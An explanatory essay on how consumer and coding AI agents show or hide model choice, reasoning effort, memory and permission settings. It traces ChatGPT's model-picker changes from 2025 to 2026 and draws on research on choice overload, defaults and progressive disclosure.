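# How consumer AI agents hide model and reasoning settings, and what users can still understand and control

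## What the settings do and which products show them

A consumer AI agent is software for the general public that carries out multi-step tasks for people, using tools such as email, a web browser or files. People direct it mainly by chat. An AI model does the work, and technical settings control which version of the model answers, how much it reasons first, and how much text it can take into account at once. Coding agents, which do software work, usually show these settings on screen. The consumer agents that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering by the autumn of 2026 look more like messaging apps.

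In Claude Duet, Anthropic's consumer agent, the user types a request such as "find the email about a refund, draft a reply and send it" into a single message thread. The product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a very similar exchange. The user asks for a slide deck to go to an investor, and the app returns a finished email and asks whether to send it from the user's account, which is the only decision the user has to make.

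Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send the shop the same email less directly, through an extension for the Chrome browser. The extension lets it open tabs, click through pages and fill in forms with the user's own logins, as Anthropic explained when the extension left its preview phase in the summer of 2026. Before typing anything, the user can choose a model from a menu and set a permission mode, which determines how often the software stops to ask. In the extension's Manual mode, Claude pauses before each action until the user chooses Allow or Deny, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Opening the message, starting the reply, filling it in and pressing Send could each bring up a request.

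### The parts of an agent

A model is a trained program that generates text in small units called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. On its own it can only write, so it uses tools, which are outside software such as a mailbox search, to do other things. The agent is the program that connects the model to its tools. It sends the model some text, and the model produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The refund request might take six rounds of this: search, open a message, open an earlier message in the same thread, draft, wait for the user, send.

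Reasoning is text that the model generates to work through a problem before it answers or acts. An effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does. Users pick the model itself from a model menu, which many products call a model picker. Routing means that software picks the model or the effort level for each request. A fallback is a switch to another model, usually a weaker one, because the user has hit a usage limit, something has broken or a safety rule applies.

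A model's context is everything it can take into account at one moment, including the company's instructions, the user's messages, and the emails that the search returned. Context has a maximum size. When a long task approaches that limit, the agent can replace older material with a shorter summary and continue, a process called compaction. Memory is information that the product stores outside the context and brings back in later conversations. Anthropic introduced it in the Claude app so that people wouldn't have to explain their projects again each time.

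A permission is a rule about what the agent may read or do. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes permissions from access. Connecting a mail account gives ChatGPT access, while the permission settings determine when ChatGPT may read from that account or act in it. In an approval request, the agent pauses to ask the user to allow one particular action. The activity record is where the interface shows what the agent did, which tools it used and whose data it worked on.

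### What each setting changes

A stronger model gets more of the hard steps right, and generally costs more per token. It may not improve the refund reply, since almost any current model can write a polite paragraph. The stronger model starts to matter when the mailbox holds four refunds from the same shop and the agent has to work out which one the user means. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), written for start-ups, describes the choice as matching the model to the workload while managing time and cost.

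The model also affects predictability. Two models given the same request will word the reply differently and may take different steps. A single model also varies from run to run, because text generation normally involves some chance, so fixing the model removes only one source of variation. Routing between models brings that source back. For example, Replit can switch models as the task changes in Replit Agent, a coding agent that builds software from written descriptions.

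At higher effort, a model generates more tokens, one after another, so the user waits longer and the bill grows. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning add 100 seconds before the user sees anything. Some products shorten this wait. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin its answer while it is still thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The benefit of higher effort depends on the task, as does the extra cost. Replit says higher effort can raise the cost to as much as about double on the toughest tasks, but often adds little or nothing on simple ones.

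That figure does not measure reasoning alone, though. Replit defines Effort as the amount of reasoning the selected model does for a response, but at higher Effort the agent also sends hard requests to its most capable models. On ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, the levels from Instant to Extra High run on GPT-6 Sol, while the reasoning option also named Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra and lacks the other levels' interactive displays. So a control labelled as effort may change the model too, and users can infer little about "high" in one product from "high" in another.

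People easily mistake speed for effort, which is a separate setting that controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI sells an Ultrafast tier for Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex that runs the same model faster. Among OpenAI's Pro subscriptions, only the $500-a-month plan includes it.

The cost of context is less obvious, because the agent passes the whole context to the model again at every round. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each round adds *a* tokens, then over *n* rounds the model processes

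*n·c + a·n(n − 1)/2*

tokens of input. With a start of 5,000 tokens, 2,000 more per round and 20 rounds, that makes 480,000 tokens, although the context itself never grows beyond 45,000. Providers can reuse earlier computation and charge less for repeated text, but the growth is still faster than the number of rounds. Now let the agent compact after round ten and bring the context down from 25,000 tokens to 8,000. The total falls to about 335,000, including the 25,000 that the model must process to write the summary. The saving is roughly 30 per cent, and the price is detail: if the summary omits the refund's reference number, the model no longer has it unless the agent looks it up again.

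Memory saves the user typing and can improve replies, for instance by supplying the tone the user prefers. It also makes the agent harder to predict, because the same prompt can produce different results for two people, or for one person a month later.

Permission settings change how long a task waits for a person and which mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them, but they don't change the model's ability. They can also affect usage limits. Claude's browser extension has an automatic mode that shows fewer permission requests than Manual mode and runs safety checks in the background instead, and Anthropic warns that these checks use more of the subscriber's limit. The "Skip all approvals" mode neither pauses for approval nor runs safety checks.

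### Muse, dots and Duet

Meta's Muse was the first of the three agents, and the headline *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) presents OpenAI's later agent as a reply to it. *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026) reports that anyone with a Facebook or Instagram account can start using Muse more or less immediately. Its screen resembles a Facebook Messenger conversation. Muse is free, with paid tiers for people who reach the usage limits. Radochia had it scan eBay and a mailbox through the day and never used more than half of the weekly allowance, which the app displays.

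The controls Radochia describes set how often Muse scans and sends messages. A Feed section collects reminders and finished tasks, and an Ideas section suggests new tasks. The Week's *Muse* (2026), a digest of reviews, adds detail on what users can see and allow. Eli Tan of *The New York Times* watched the agent move through websites in a tiny browser window and found that it would not buy anything without checking first. Tan had given it access to bank accounts, Gmail and several other services to get the most out of it. Reece Rogers of *Wired* was impressed by the browsing but uneasy about the long-term memory, which stores details of a user's interactions and preferences.

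OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer and browser, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge reports. At launch it ran on GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers to the more expensive plans got dots first, and for a month their dots did not count towards their usage allowances. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December at no extra charge, which the company attributed to efficiency gains. The expansion also covered the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example similar to the refund email: a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

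In its launch note, OpenAI asks users for a goal, the apps the dot needs and a decision about what it may do on its own, but not for a model or effort level. The help article *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can review the work, change direction as it proceeds and pause the dot at any time, and that a dot starts with what ChatGPT's memory already holds. US Pro subscribers can also reach their dot by text message, in beta, with the same memory and connected apps. Since December, users have also been able to follow, stop or redirect background work in an activity view.

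Claude Duet is the least widely available. Anthropic opened it as a research preview on 21 October (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026), with a waiting list for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet costs them nothing extra but counts toward the same usage limits as the rest of Claude. Anthropic built it for professionals and small-business owners, so it is only loosely a product for the general public, and designed it around one model, Claude Opus 5.5. Duet sends a short brief each morning, monitors connected apps during the day, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. The product page shows one such check, a card for a $640 permit fee with buttons to approve or postpone the payment.

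A product without a visible model menu doesn't necessarily use a cheap model. Duet's users get a model from Anthropic's Opus line, whereas in July Claude Code defaulted to Sonnet 5, from a less expensive line, for subscribers to the same Pro plan. A product may also have a model menu deeper in its settings that its launch note or product page doesn't mention. These documents do show what the companies present to new users, which is mostly goals, apps and approvals.

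### Coding agents, and ChatGPT in between

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users choose the model and reasoning effort from the options in their plan. Its desktop app keeps a manually selected model when new ones become available. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* lists conversation settings and speed options among the newer model family's additions to Codex. According to *OpenAI lets Codex drive Mac apps while locked*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, Codex asks for permission before operating each new program on a Mac, and users can choose to always allow that program. A keyboard shortcut adds an image and the text of an app window to the context, and users can check on, steer or pause long tasks. When code is finished, Codex shows summaries and line-by-line differences.

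In Claude Code, the user can change the model by typing a command or opening a menu. Sonnet 5 brought a context window of a million tokens, and adaptive thinking, which adjusts the amount of reasoning to the problem, is on by default. An organisation's administrator can set a default model, which the menu labels as such. The menu does not fully control the helper agent that Claude Code uses for some exploratory work. Until the summer of 2026, this agent ran on Haiku, Anthropic's small model, whatever the user had picked for the session. Since then it has used the session's model, capped at Opus.

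Replit Agent shows the most settings, but only to paying users. In Power and Max modes, subscribers to its Core and Pro plans can leave the choice of model to automatic routing or pick one from a list, and a slider sets Effort from Low to Max. In chat, they can also send one prompt to as many as four models and compare the results, at about four times the cost of a single run. Free Mode hides the model menu as completely as any messaging app does. Replit states that users cannot choose a model in this mode because routing always selects it.

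ChatGPT falls between the two kinds of product. Its Chat tab is for everyone, yet OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help collection has an article on choosing a model and a thinking level. In the Chat tab, users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get GPT-6 Sol, while those on the Free plan and the paid Go plan get GPT-6 Luna. ChatGPT Work, the part of the app for longer jobs with files and websites, adds Power presets, which each combine a model with an effort level. One pairs GPT-6.1 Sol with Light effort. When GPT-6.1 Terra arrived on 26 October, OpenAI told some Plus and Pro users that they might see Terra with Medium effort instead. A preset lets users make one choice instead of two, but OpenAI decides which model and effort level it contains. Users who want a specific model can still pick it from a list.

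The table compares the products as they stood between July and early December 2026. A dash means it is unclear whether the product has the control.

| Product | Model | Effort | Context and memory | Permissions | Activity record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse | – | – | Long-term memory of interactions and preferences | User connects accounts; agent checks before purchases | Live browser window; Feed of tasks and reminders |
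| dots | GPT-6 Astra at launch | – | Starts from ChatGPT memory; shared between app and text messages | User sets what the dot may do alone | Activity view with stop and redirect |
| Claude Duet | Opus 5.5 | – | One thread; memory from the Claude app | Approval cards, for example for emails and payments | Morning brief and messages in the thread |
| ChatGPT, Chat tab | User can choose; options depend on plan | Instant to Extra High, plus Pro | Notice on the Free plan when the context is full | Settings for reading from and acting in connected apps | Progress of parallel agents, with GPT-6 Pro |
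| ChatGPT Work | Power presets or a model list | Part of each preset | – | Tasks pause at actions that need approval | – |
| Codex | User chooses | User chooses, within the plan | User can add app windows by shortcut | Consent for each new Mac app, or "always allowed" | Summaries and differences in code |
| Claude Code | Menu or typed command | Adaptive by default with Sonnet 5 | Up to a million tokens with Sonnet 5 | Several modes, including Manual | Review of differences in the desktop app |
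| Replit Agent | Automatic or manual; automatic only in Free Mode | Slider from Low to Max | – | – | – |

The table has more entries for permissions than for effort, and consumer agents compare well with coding agents on permissions. Whether consumer agents give users less control overall depends a good deal on what "control" means.

### Three meanings of "control"

Control over settings means choosing the model, the effort and the size of the context. Control over the task means setting the goal, correcting the agent as it works, deciding how often it works, and stopping it. Control over actions in the world means using permissions and approval requests to decide what the agent may do that affects other people, money or records. In the refund case, a user with control over settings could have a stronger model write the reply. A user with control over the task could tell the agent that the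 refund is for the shoes, not the coat. A user with control over actions could read the draft and decline to send it.

A product can give users a lot of one kind of control and little of another. Someone who picks the best model in Claude Code but tells the browser extension to skip all approvals has a great deal of control over settings but has given up the chance to check each action. A Muse user who has never heard of reasoning effort can still decide how often it scans a mailbox, and is still asked before it spends money. Companies also use the word "control" loosely. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", but its subheadings are safeguards, access and permissions, and the review and approval of actions, so the promise is about actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise describes Custom Rules, which let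 users set preferences for how a dot acts, and a separate check before it acts.

The three affect one another. A weaker model, or one with too little effort, is more likely to answer the wrong email, so the user has more mistakes to catch when approving replies before they go out. Approval requests take up the time and attention that people hoped to save by handing over the task. Control over the task can also come too late to control actions, since pausing a dot stops its work but doesn't unsend a reply that has already gone to the shop.

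## Deciding which settings to hide, and from whom

Designers can take away control over settings more easily than any other kind of control. People who give an agent access to their mailbox would soon notice a missing stop button or approval card, but many would never notice that they couldn't choose the model. Designers can choose from roughly four arrangements, and one product can use several, for different settings or different people.

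The simplest design has no setting, and the company decides for the user. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026) found no model menu in Muse, and Replit's Free Mode has none either. Other products choose automatically but let the user override the choice. Replit's paying subscribers, for example, can let the software choose a model or pick one from a list. Named presets, like the Power presets in ChatGPT Work, reduce the choice to a few labelled options. Full control lets the user set the model and the reasoning effort separately, as in Codex.

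In practice these arrangements overlap. In April 2026 OpenAI added Fast answers to ChatGPT, which answers common factual questions more quickly but ignores the user's memory and past chats. Users can override this automatic choice in their personalisation settings, but those who don't know about the switch effectively have no setting.

### The argument for removal

Polat, a product designer who has worked for companies such as Netflix and Peloton, found ChatGPT clunky when returning to it after using Muse. In the desktop app, Polat had to choose between ChatGPT and Codex, between this computer and the cloud, and between Chat and Work, as well as select a project and a reasoning level. "Just give me one chat that orchestrates all of it in the background," Polat writes. Muse does that, and Polat thinks its main achievement is that people can picture it as a personal helper with its own computer.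 Someone who pictures it that way knows roughly how to hand over a refund email without learning any technical terms.

Muse had been topping the US App Store for some time when Polat wrote, but this is weak evidence for removing menus, because Polat also credits Muse's free access, generous limits and cute avatars. Advertising matters most here. Meta earns money from it rather than from selling tokens, so it can let people use Muse without thinking about what a request costs. When an agent draws on a paid allowance, as Claude Duet does, its decision to reason longer uses up some of what the user has bought.

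OpenAI's executives had argued against the menu since early 2025. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that February, according to Fortune (2025). In August, he called the menu a "very confusing mess" while briefing reporters before the launch of GPT-5 (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told The Verge that average users found it "cognitively overwhelming" to work out which model suited which question (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*). He denied that cost was the motive.

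ChatGPT's mid-2025 model menu was hard to defend. It listed GPT-4o next to o4-mini, two names that differ mainly in the order of a letter and a digit, and o4-mini-high next to o3, without saying which was better. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025) included the complaint that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were stuck on GPT-4o and didn't know which other models were better.

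Removing model names doesn't guarantee fewer choices, though. *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to the desktop app OpenAI released in July 2026, which combined Chat, Work and Codex. The analyst Benedict Evans asked how a project, a task and a chat differ. The writer Federico Viticci complained that chats, work agents and coding agents had become a new source of confusion, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Neither complaint was about models. If a designer removes the model menu but then asks people to choose between three modes, users still face much the same problem.

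### The argument for keeping control

People who objected to GPT-5 had particular kinds of work in mind. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found that GPT-5 felt different enough to get in the way. In *The model picker disappeared* (2026), written after the menu had vanished from the Android app, ChatGPT Plus subscriber don_tshop_adopt wrote, "Different models have different tone, pacing, reasoning style, and continuity." Someone partway through a novel is worse off with a more capable model if it writes in a different voice.

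This subscriber asked OpenAI to restore the menu or at least to show the model's name and reasoning mode at the top of the chat. The second request is much easier to grant, since OpenAI would still choose the model and mode.

Developers make a related argument about predictability. Willison, a software developer, argued that automatic choice makes responses much less predictable because a change of model can alter the answer dramatically. Willison also accepted that the old menu was notoriously bad and had left many people on an ageing default. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded an AI sales company, told Goldman: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

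A model menu gives users less predictability than its defenders hope. Even a fixed model's output varies from run to run, and companies change models without renaming them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 and again on 24 June, changing its style and how it handles pushback. A novelist who started using it at its release on 5 May would have worked with three slightly different versions by the end of June.

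Software that chooses for users may serve the company's interests rather than theirs. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that users have no reason to let a company pick for them, because platforms push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many ChatGPT users suspected this in 2025. A menu at least lets suspicious users insist on their own choice, but it protects them only if they can tell a cheap answer from a good one.

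Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the underlying question publicly twice in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* printed the debates as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, in which people see the things they are working on, act on them in small reversible steps and see the result immediately. He argued that such interfaces are predictable and leave people responsible for what happens. Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that people had too many tasks, too much changing information and too little training to do everything by hand, so they needed software that learned their habits and acted for them. She saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and wanted users to be able to understand and trust them.

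Anyone who asks an agent to chase a refund has already accepted Maes's case for delegation, at least for that errand. A model menu is a poor example of the direct manipulation Shneiderman wanted. The user picks a name and gets an answer, but never sees what another model would have written, so they can't learn what difference the choice made. Replit's side-by-side comparison of models comes closer to Shneiderman's ideal.

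### Whether choice really burdens people

Psychologists have spent decades testing the general form of Turley's claim, that having many options can overwhelm people. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described an experiment in a food shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at a table with six jams, 30 per cent bought one, compared with 3 per cent at a table with 24 jams. The result became famous as choice overload, the idea that more options can leave people less able or less willing to choose.

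Later experiments often failed to find that extra choice harms people. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. On average, the effect of offering more options was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The results varied widely, with extra choice harming people in some experiments and helping them in others.

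In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman therefore combined 99 results to find out when the harm appears. They found four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they prefer, and they want to spend little effort choosing. ChatGPT's mid-2025 menu met all four. The model names didn't follow a common scale, most users had no preference among models, and they had come to ask about something else.

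Turley was probably right that that menu overwhelmed people, but it would be wrong to say that every menu does. The number of options matters less than whether a person can compare them. Instant, Medium and High form a single scale, so a user only has to decide how long to wait. The same research explains why the novelist didn't feel burdened. Someone who already knows they want GPT-4o can find it almost as easily in a list of ten as in a list of three.

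None of these experiments involved AI settings. One important difference is that the shoppers could leave without jam, whereas a ChatGPT user who ignores the menu still gets an answer from the company's default model. The likelier harm is therefore that users will stick with the default, and the evidence for that tendency is much stronger. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies that varied what happens if people do nothing. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option.

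Software users seem to behave the same way. In 2011, the usability consultant Jared Spool described an informal exercise in which a team collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users. Fewer than 5 per cent had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and people who had left it off assumed Microsoft had a reason. This suggests that putting a control in the settings may not give ordinary users a real choice.

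Companies also set defaults by watching what most people pick. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default for new Health connections in ChatGPT so that it can use connected health data without asking each time, unless users have changed their general plugin settings. OpenAI explained that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen this. The change saves most people a step, but up to three in ten new users, if they resemble existing ones, will have to find a setting to get the behaviour they prefer. Majority preference is a reasonable basis for choosing a default effort level, where the minority loses a few seconds, but a weaker one for health data, where people who miss the setting may have their medical records read without being asked each time.

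### ChatGPT's menu, August 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI has tried all four arrangements on hundreds of millions of people, often within a few months of each other. No other product gives as much evidence about hiding settings, although OpenAI ran none of these changes as a public experiment. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's release notes.

| Date | Plans affected | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
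| 7 August 2025 | Free and paid | GPT-5 switches automatically between quick answers and reasoning; paid plans keep a short menu; older models disappear |
| 12 August 2025 | Mainly paid | Auto, Fast and Thinking modes; GPT-4o returns for all paid users |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Pro, Business | Thinking time of Standard or Extended; Pro adds Light and Heavy |
| 11 December 2025 | Free, Go | Automatic switching ends; Instant by default, Thinking by hand |
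| 13 February 2026 | All | GPT-4o and several other older models retire |
| 17 March 2026 | Paid | Three tiers: Instant, Thinking and Pro, depending on plan |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus, Pro | Instant, Medium and High; Pro plans add Extra High, Pro Standard and Pro Extended |
| 6 August 2026 | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Slider for Plus and Pro; Think button for Free and Go from the following week |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus, Pro | Automatic switching ends, except for safety |

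The GPT-5 launch kept a model menu for paying subscribers. Plus subscribers could select GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking, and Pro subscribers also had a stronger version, while free users got a single system that chose for them. OpenAI removed eight older models without a transition period, so existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. At first, only customers on the $200 Pro plan could still use GPT-4o, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

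The reversal started the next day, when Altman admitted, in an update that Willison reproduced, that the automatic switch had been out of order for much of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to return GPT-4o to Plus subscribers, show which model was answering and make it easier to trigger reasoning by hand. By 12 August, five days after the launch, users could choose Auto, Fast or Thinking, and paying users had GPT-4o back along with a setting that revealed more models. Turning that setting on gave them at least eight options, as many as OpenAI had just retired, which fits the claim in The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted".

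Within a few days of GPT-5's release, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, according to figures Altman published and Willison quoted. Among Plus subscribers, the share had risen from 7 to 24 per cent.

The old figures show how strongly the default influenced people. Even among Plus subscribers, paying $20 a month, 93 per cent didn't use reasoning on a typical day. Fast Company's *You’re using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) concluded from this that many people weren't using AI fully. That goes a little too far, since many questions don't need reasoning, and a person who uses it once a week is counted as a non-user on the other six days.

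The new figures are harder to interpret because Altman didn't separate people whom the software sent to a reasoning model from people who chose one. Launch-week curiosity probably contributed to the rise, particularly among Plus subscribers, who could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. Among free users, the automatic switch is the most likely cause, because curiosity alone is unlikely to produce a sevenfold rise in a few days. The figures also don't show whether people got better answers or were willing to wait for them.

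On 11 December OpenAI ended automatic switching for free and Go users, many of whom apparently didn't want to wait for reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting, in which an unnamed source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and said in its own notes that the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost-cutting.

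These explanations are compatible, because sending more people to reasoning can both raise OpenAI's costs and drive visitors away. The episode also complicates the old suspicion that routing steers people to cheaper models. In August 2025 the router moved many more people to expensive models, but by December people on the free plan got the cheapest model by default and had to ask for reasoning. Calling that arrangement a "choice" is generous, because few people had asked for reasoning under the old menu.

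Nine months later OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro as well. It had set out to replace the menu with a router, but by September 2026 ordinary ChatGPT conversations had a menu and almost no router. Hiding the choice may not work in a chat, where a person is watching the screen and waiting for a reply. But a consumer agent often works while its owner is doing something else, and twenty extra minutes of reasoning overnight don't bother anyone. The strongest known objection to automatic choice in ChatGPT, that users have to wait, is therefore weaker for Muse, dots or Duet, at least for background work.

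### Presets that change underneath

The tiers of March and June 2026 are named presets, and they improve on the names of 2025. But the company can change what a preset's label stands for, which is less of a problem with a list of models. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also unintentionally shortened Extended, so people who had chosen more reasoning got less of it under the same name for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

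OpenAI also warns that thinking times aren't comparable from one model to the next. So users can rely only on a preset's position on a scale (more than Medium, less than Extra High). That is enough for writing a refund email, but a developer comparing this month's results with last month's also needs to know the model and its settings.

OpenAI dropped Thinking Light when it revised the scale in June. According to WinCentral, fewer than 1 per cent of paid subscribers had used it. The figure is second-hand and, even if accurate, is weak evidence. OpenAI had introduced Light for Pro subscribers only, and if that restriction still applied, most paid subscribers couldn't have used it. Designers who rely on usage data to decide what to hide should measure usage among people who had the control and knew about it, usually a much smaller group than all customers.

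### Losing a menu and losing a model

The August 2025 backlash against OpenAI is the standard example in arguments against hidden settings, but its cause is hard to isolate. In the same week, OpenAI made automatic model selection the default, removed models that people liked, and lowered usage limits for paying subscribers, and the automatic switcher broke on its first day. People angry about any of these could describe it as a loss of control.

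Most of the anger that Willison found on Reddit concerned GPT-4o. In an interview with Heath (2025), *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley called the failure to keep GPT-4o available for a while "a miss" and said he was surprised by how attached people were to a model's personality. Futurism's *What Obsession?* describes OpenAI as blindsided by the strength of that feeling. These users might have been happy with an app that had no menu and secretly ran GPT-4o, but a fuller menu without that model would not have satisfied them.

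The complaints about hiding settings are more modest. Some GPT-5 users objected to a lack of control, as Goldman reports, and some suspected that OpenAI was deceiving them. Visible modes and a label for the active model partly addressed these complaints, and OpenAI promised both within days. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who had counted up to nine options in the old menu, thought a single model was the right choice for most people, as long as OpenAI was more open about what it was doing.

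Designers of consumer agents should worry more about users losing a model they like than about users losing the menu for choosing one. People can become attached to an agent that has a name, a face and a memory of them, and they can't keep the old model when the company replaces it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before OpenAI removed GPT-4o a second time. Users got 15 days' notice before the removal on 13 February 2026. OpenAI has since said that models will generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor appears. An overlap like that helps people who care about one model's voice, and it doesn't require a permanent menu. The app can offer "keep the previous version for now" when it changes the model, and drop the offer later.

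### One step away

Progressive disclosure is the usual compromise between hiding and showing settings. The interface first shows the few options that most people need and puts the rest behind a button or menu. Jakob Nielsen, who popularised the idea among web designers, wrote in 2006 that designers have to divide the options so that people rarely need the second level, and make the way to it obvious. He also warned that people usually get lost when there are more than two levels.

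Research suggests that hiding advanced functions helps beginners learn a program. In *Training Wheels in a User Interface*, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers (1984) gave new users a word processor with its advanced functions blocked. These learners got started faster than people with the full program, lost less time to errors and did better on a later test of how the system worked. Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere (2007) found that people who used a reduced interface located the basic functions more easily but were less aware of the advanced functions it left out.

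From March 2026, ChatGPT's menu showed three tiers and put older models, effort levels and automatic switching behind a Configure button. From June, paying users of the phone apps could hold down the send button to choose a model for a single message without changing their usual one. This adds no clutter, but nothing on the screen shows that the option exists, so it suits people who read release notes.

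The Android subscriber's complaint shows what happens when the second level is hard to find. According to OpenAI's documentation, the menu was at the top of the conversation, but it wasn't there. An OpenAI employee suggested updating the app, signing in again and typing "/model" in the chat. People expect to type commands in Claude Code, but users of a phone app that has just simplified its controls are unlikely to think of trying one.

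The repeat menu is perhaps the best of ChatGPT's hidden controls. People on paid plans can click the three dots under any response to generate it again with a Thinking or Pro model. They can do this after seeing that an answer isn't good enough, so they don't have to predict which questions are hard. An "Answer now" button lets users cut reasoning short when they have waited long enough. Both controls appear when the user has a reason to want them, and neither requires any knowledge of models.

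Asking an agent to try again works only before its result is sent, such as while a refund reply is still a draft. If the agent hides its effort setting, the approval card is therefore the natural place for a button such as "Think this over again", next to the one that sends the message.

### Matching the arrangement to the person and the task

A fair test for showing a setting is whether the user has relevant information that the software lacks. Users know how much a result matters, how long they can wait and what they want it to sound like. The company knows far more about which model reads tables well. Most people therefore lose little if they never see a model's name, but nearly everyone should see a way to ask for a quick answer or a careful one. The user needs neither of these for the refund email. A tenant who wants an agent to review a lease before signing has a good reason to ask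 for care, and the file alone doesn't show that the signing is tomorrow.

People doing long creative work need a different control. A novelist wants the same model next week, so choosing a model once per project works better than a menu above every message, and the product should warn the writer before that model is withdrawn. Developers, and anyone else who runs the same task hundreds of times, should get full control. They can compare results across runs and notice when something changes, and small differences in cost per request add up for them.

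In an organisation, one person can choose the model for an agent that others use. Since May 2026, people who build shared agents in ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces have been able to choose GPT-5.5 and set how much reasoning the agent applies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*. For example, an employee who has tested an agent on the company's invoices can choose the settings for fifty colleagues who just want their invoices checked. This seems a better way to hide settings than having the provider guess what everyone needs, though it depends on the builder testing the agent.

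Consumer products mostly decide which settings to show people based on the plan they pay for. Three of the six options in ChatGPT's June menu came only with Pro plans. This is reasonable because more reasoning costs more to provide, but how much someone pays is a poor guide to how much they know. A beginner with an expensive subscription sees the longest list of options, while an experienced programmer on the free plan gets a Think button. Companies could limit how much reasoning each plan includes and still let people choose how simple their screen should be.

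Users whose needs change are the hardest to design for. Suppose someone starts by using an agent for refund emails and, a few months later, also uses it to write price quotes for a small business. The quotes have to be accurate, and their tone has to stay consistent from week to week. This user won't look for an effort setting because they have never needed one. But if they ask the agent to redo three quotes in a row, that is a good sign that quotes need more effort, and the agent can offer to spend more time on them from then on. The offer uses the user's own words for the task and leaves the refund emails as quick as before.

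The scope of such a choice needs as much care as its wording. When OpenAI introduced thinking times in September 2025, ChatGPT saved whichever level a person picked and applied it to every later question until they changed it. Someone who chose Heavy for one difficult problem would still be waiting for Heavy answers to trivial questions days later, quite possibly without remembering why. An override should make clear whether it covers this message, this kind of task or everything, and the narrowest scope is usually the safest default.

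## Choosing the model and the effort automatically

Without a model menu, the software has to pick a model for every request, usually before anyone knows how hard the request is. "Find the email about a refund and reply to it" has the same wording whether the mailbox holds one refund email or four. The software can estimate the difficulty from the wording, try a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if the result looks doubtful, or send every request to a single model that adjusts how much it reasons.

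### Guessing, trying and adapting

A classifier, a small program that reads the request before any large model does, guesses which model to use. A common version turns each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar requests in a stored collection, and picks the model that did best on those. Another version is a language model with instructions. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) prints one set of instructions, which describe Model A as fast and suited to simple and medium tasks and Model B as slower but stronger at deep reasoning, then require a yes-or-no answer on whether to use B. A longer version adds similar past questions and how the models did on them.

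Classifiers are quick, but they work from the wording of a request, without information about the four refunds. An agent can address this by routing again partway through a task, as Replit does, because the router can use the results of the first search. Switching models costs money, though, because the new model has to process the whole context from scratch, without the discount for repeated text.

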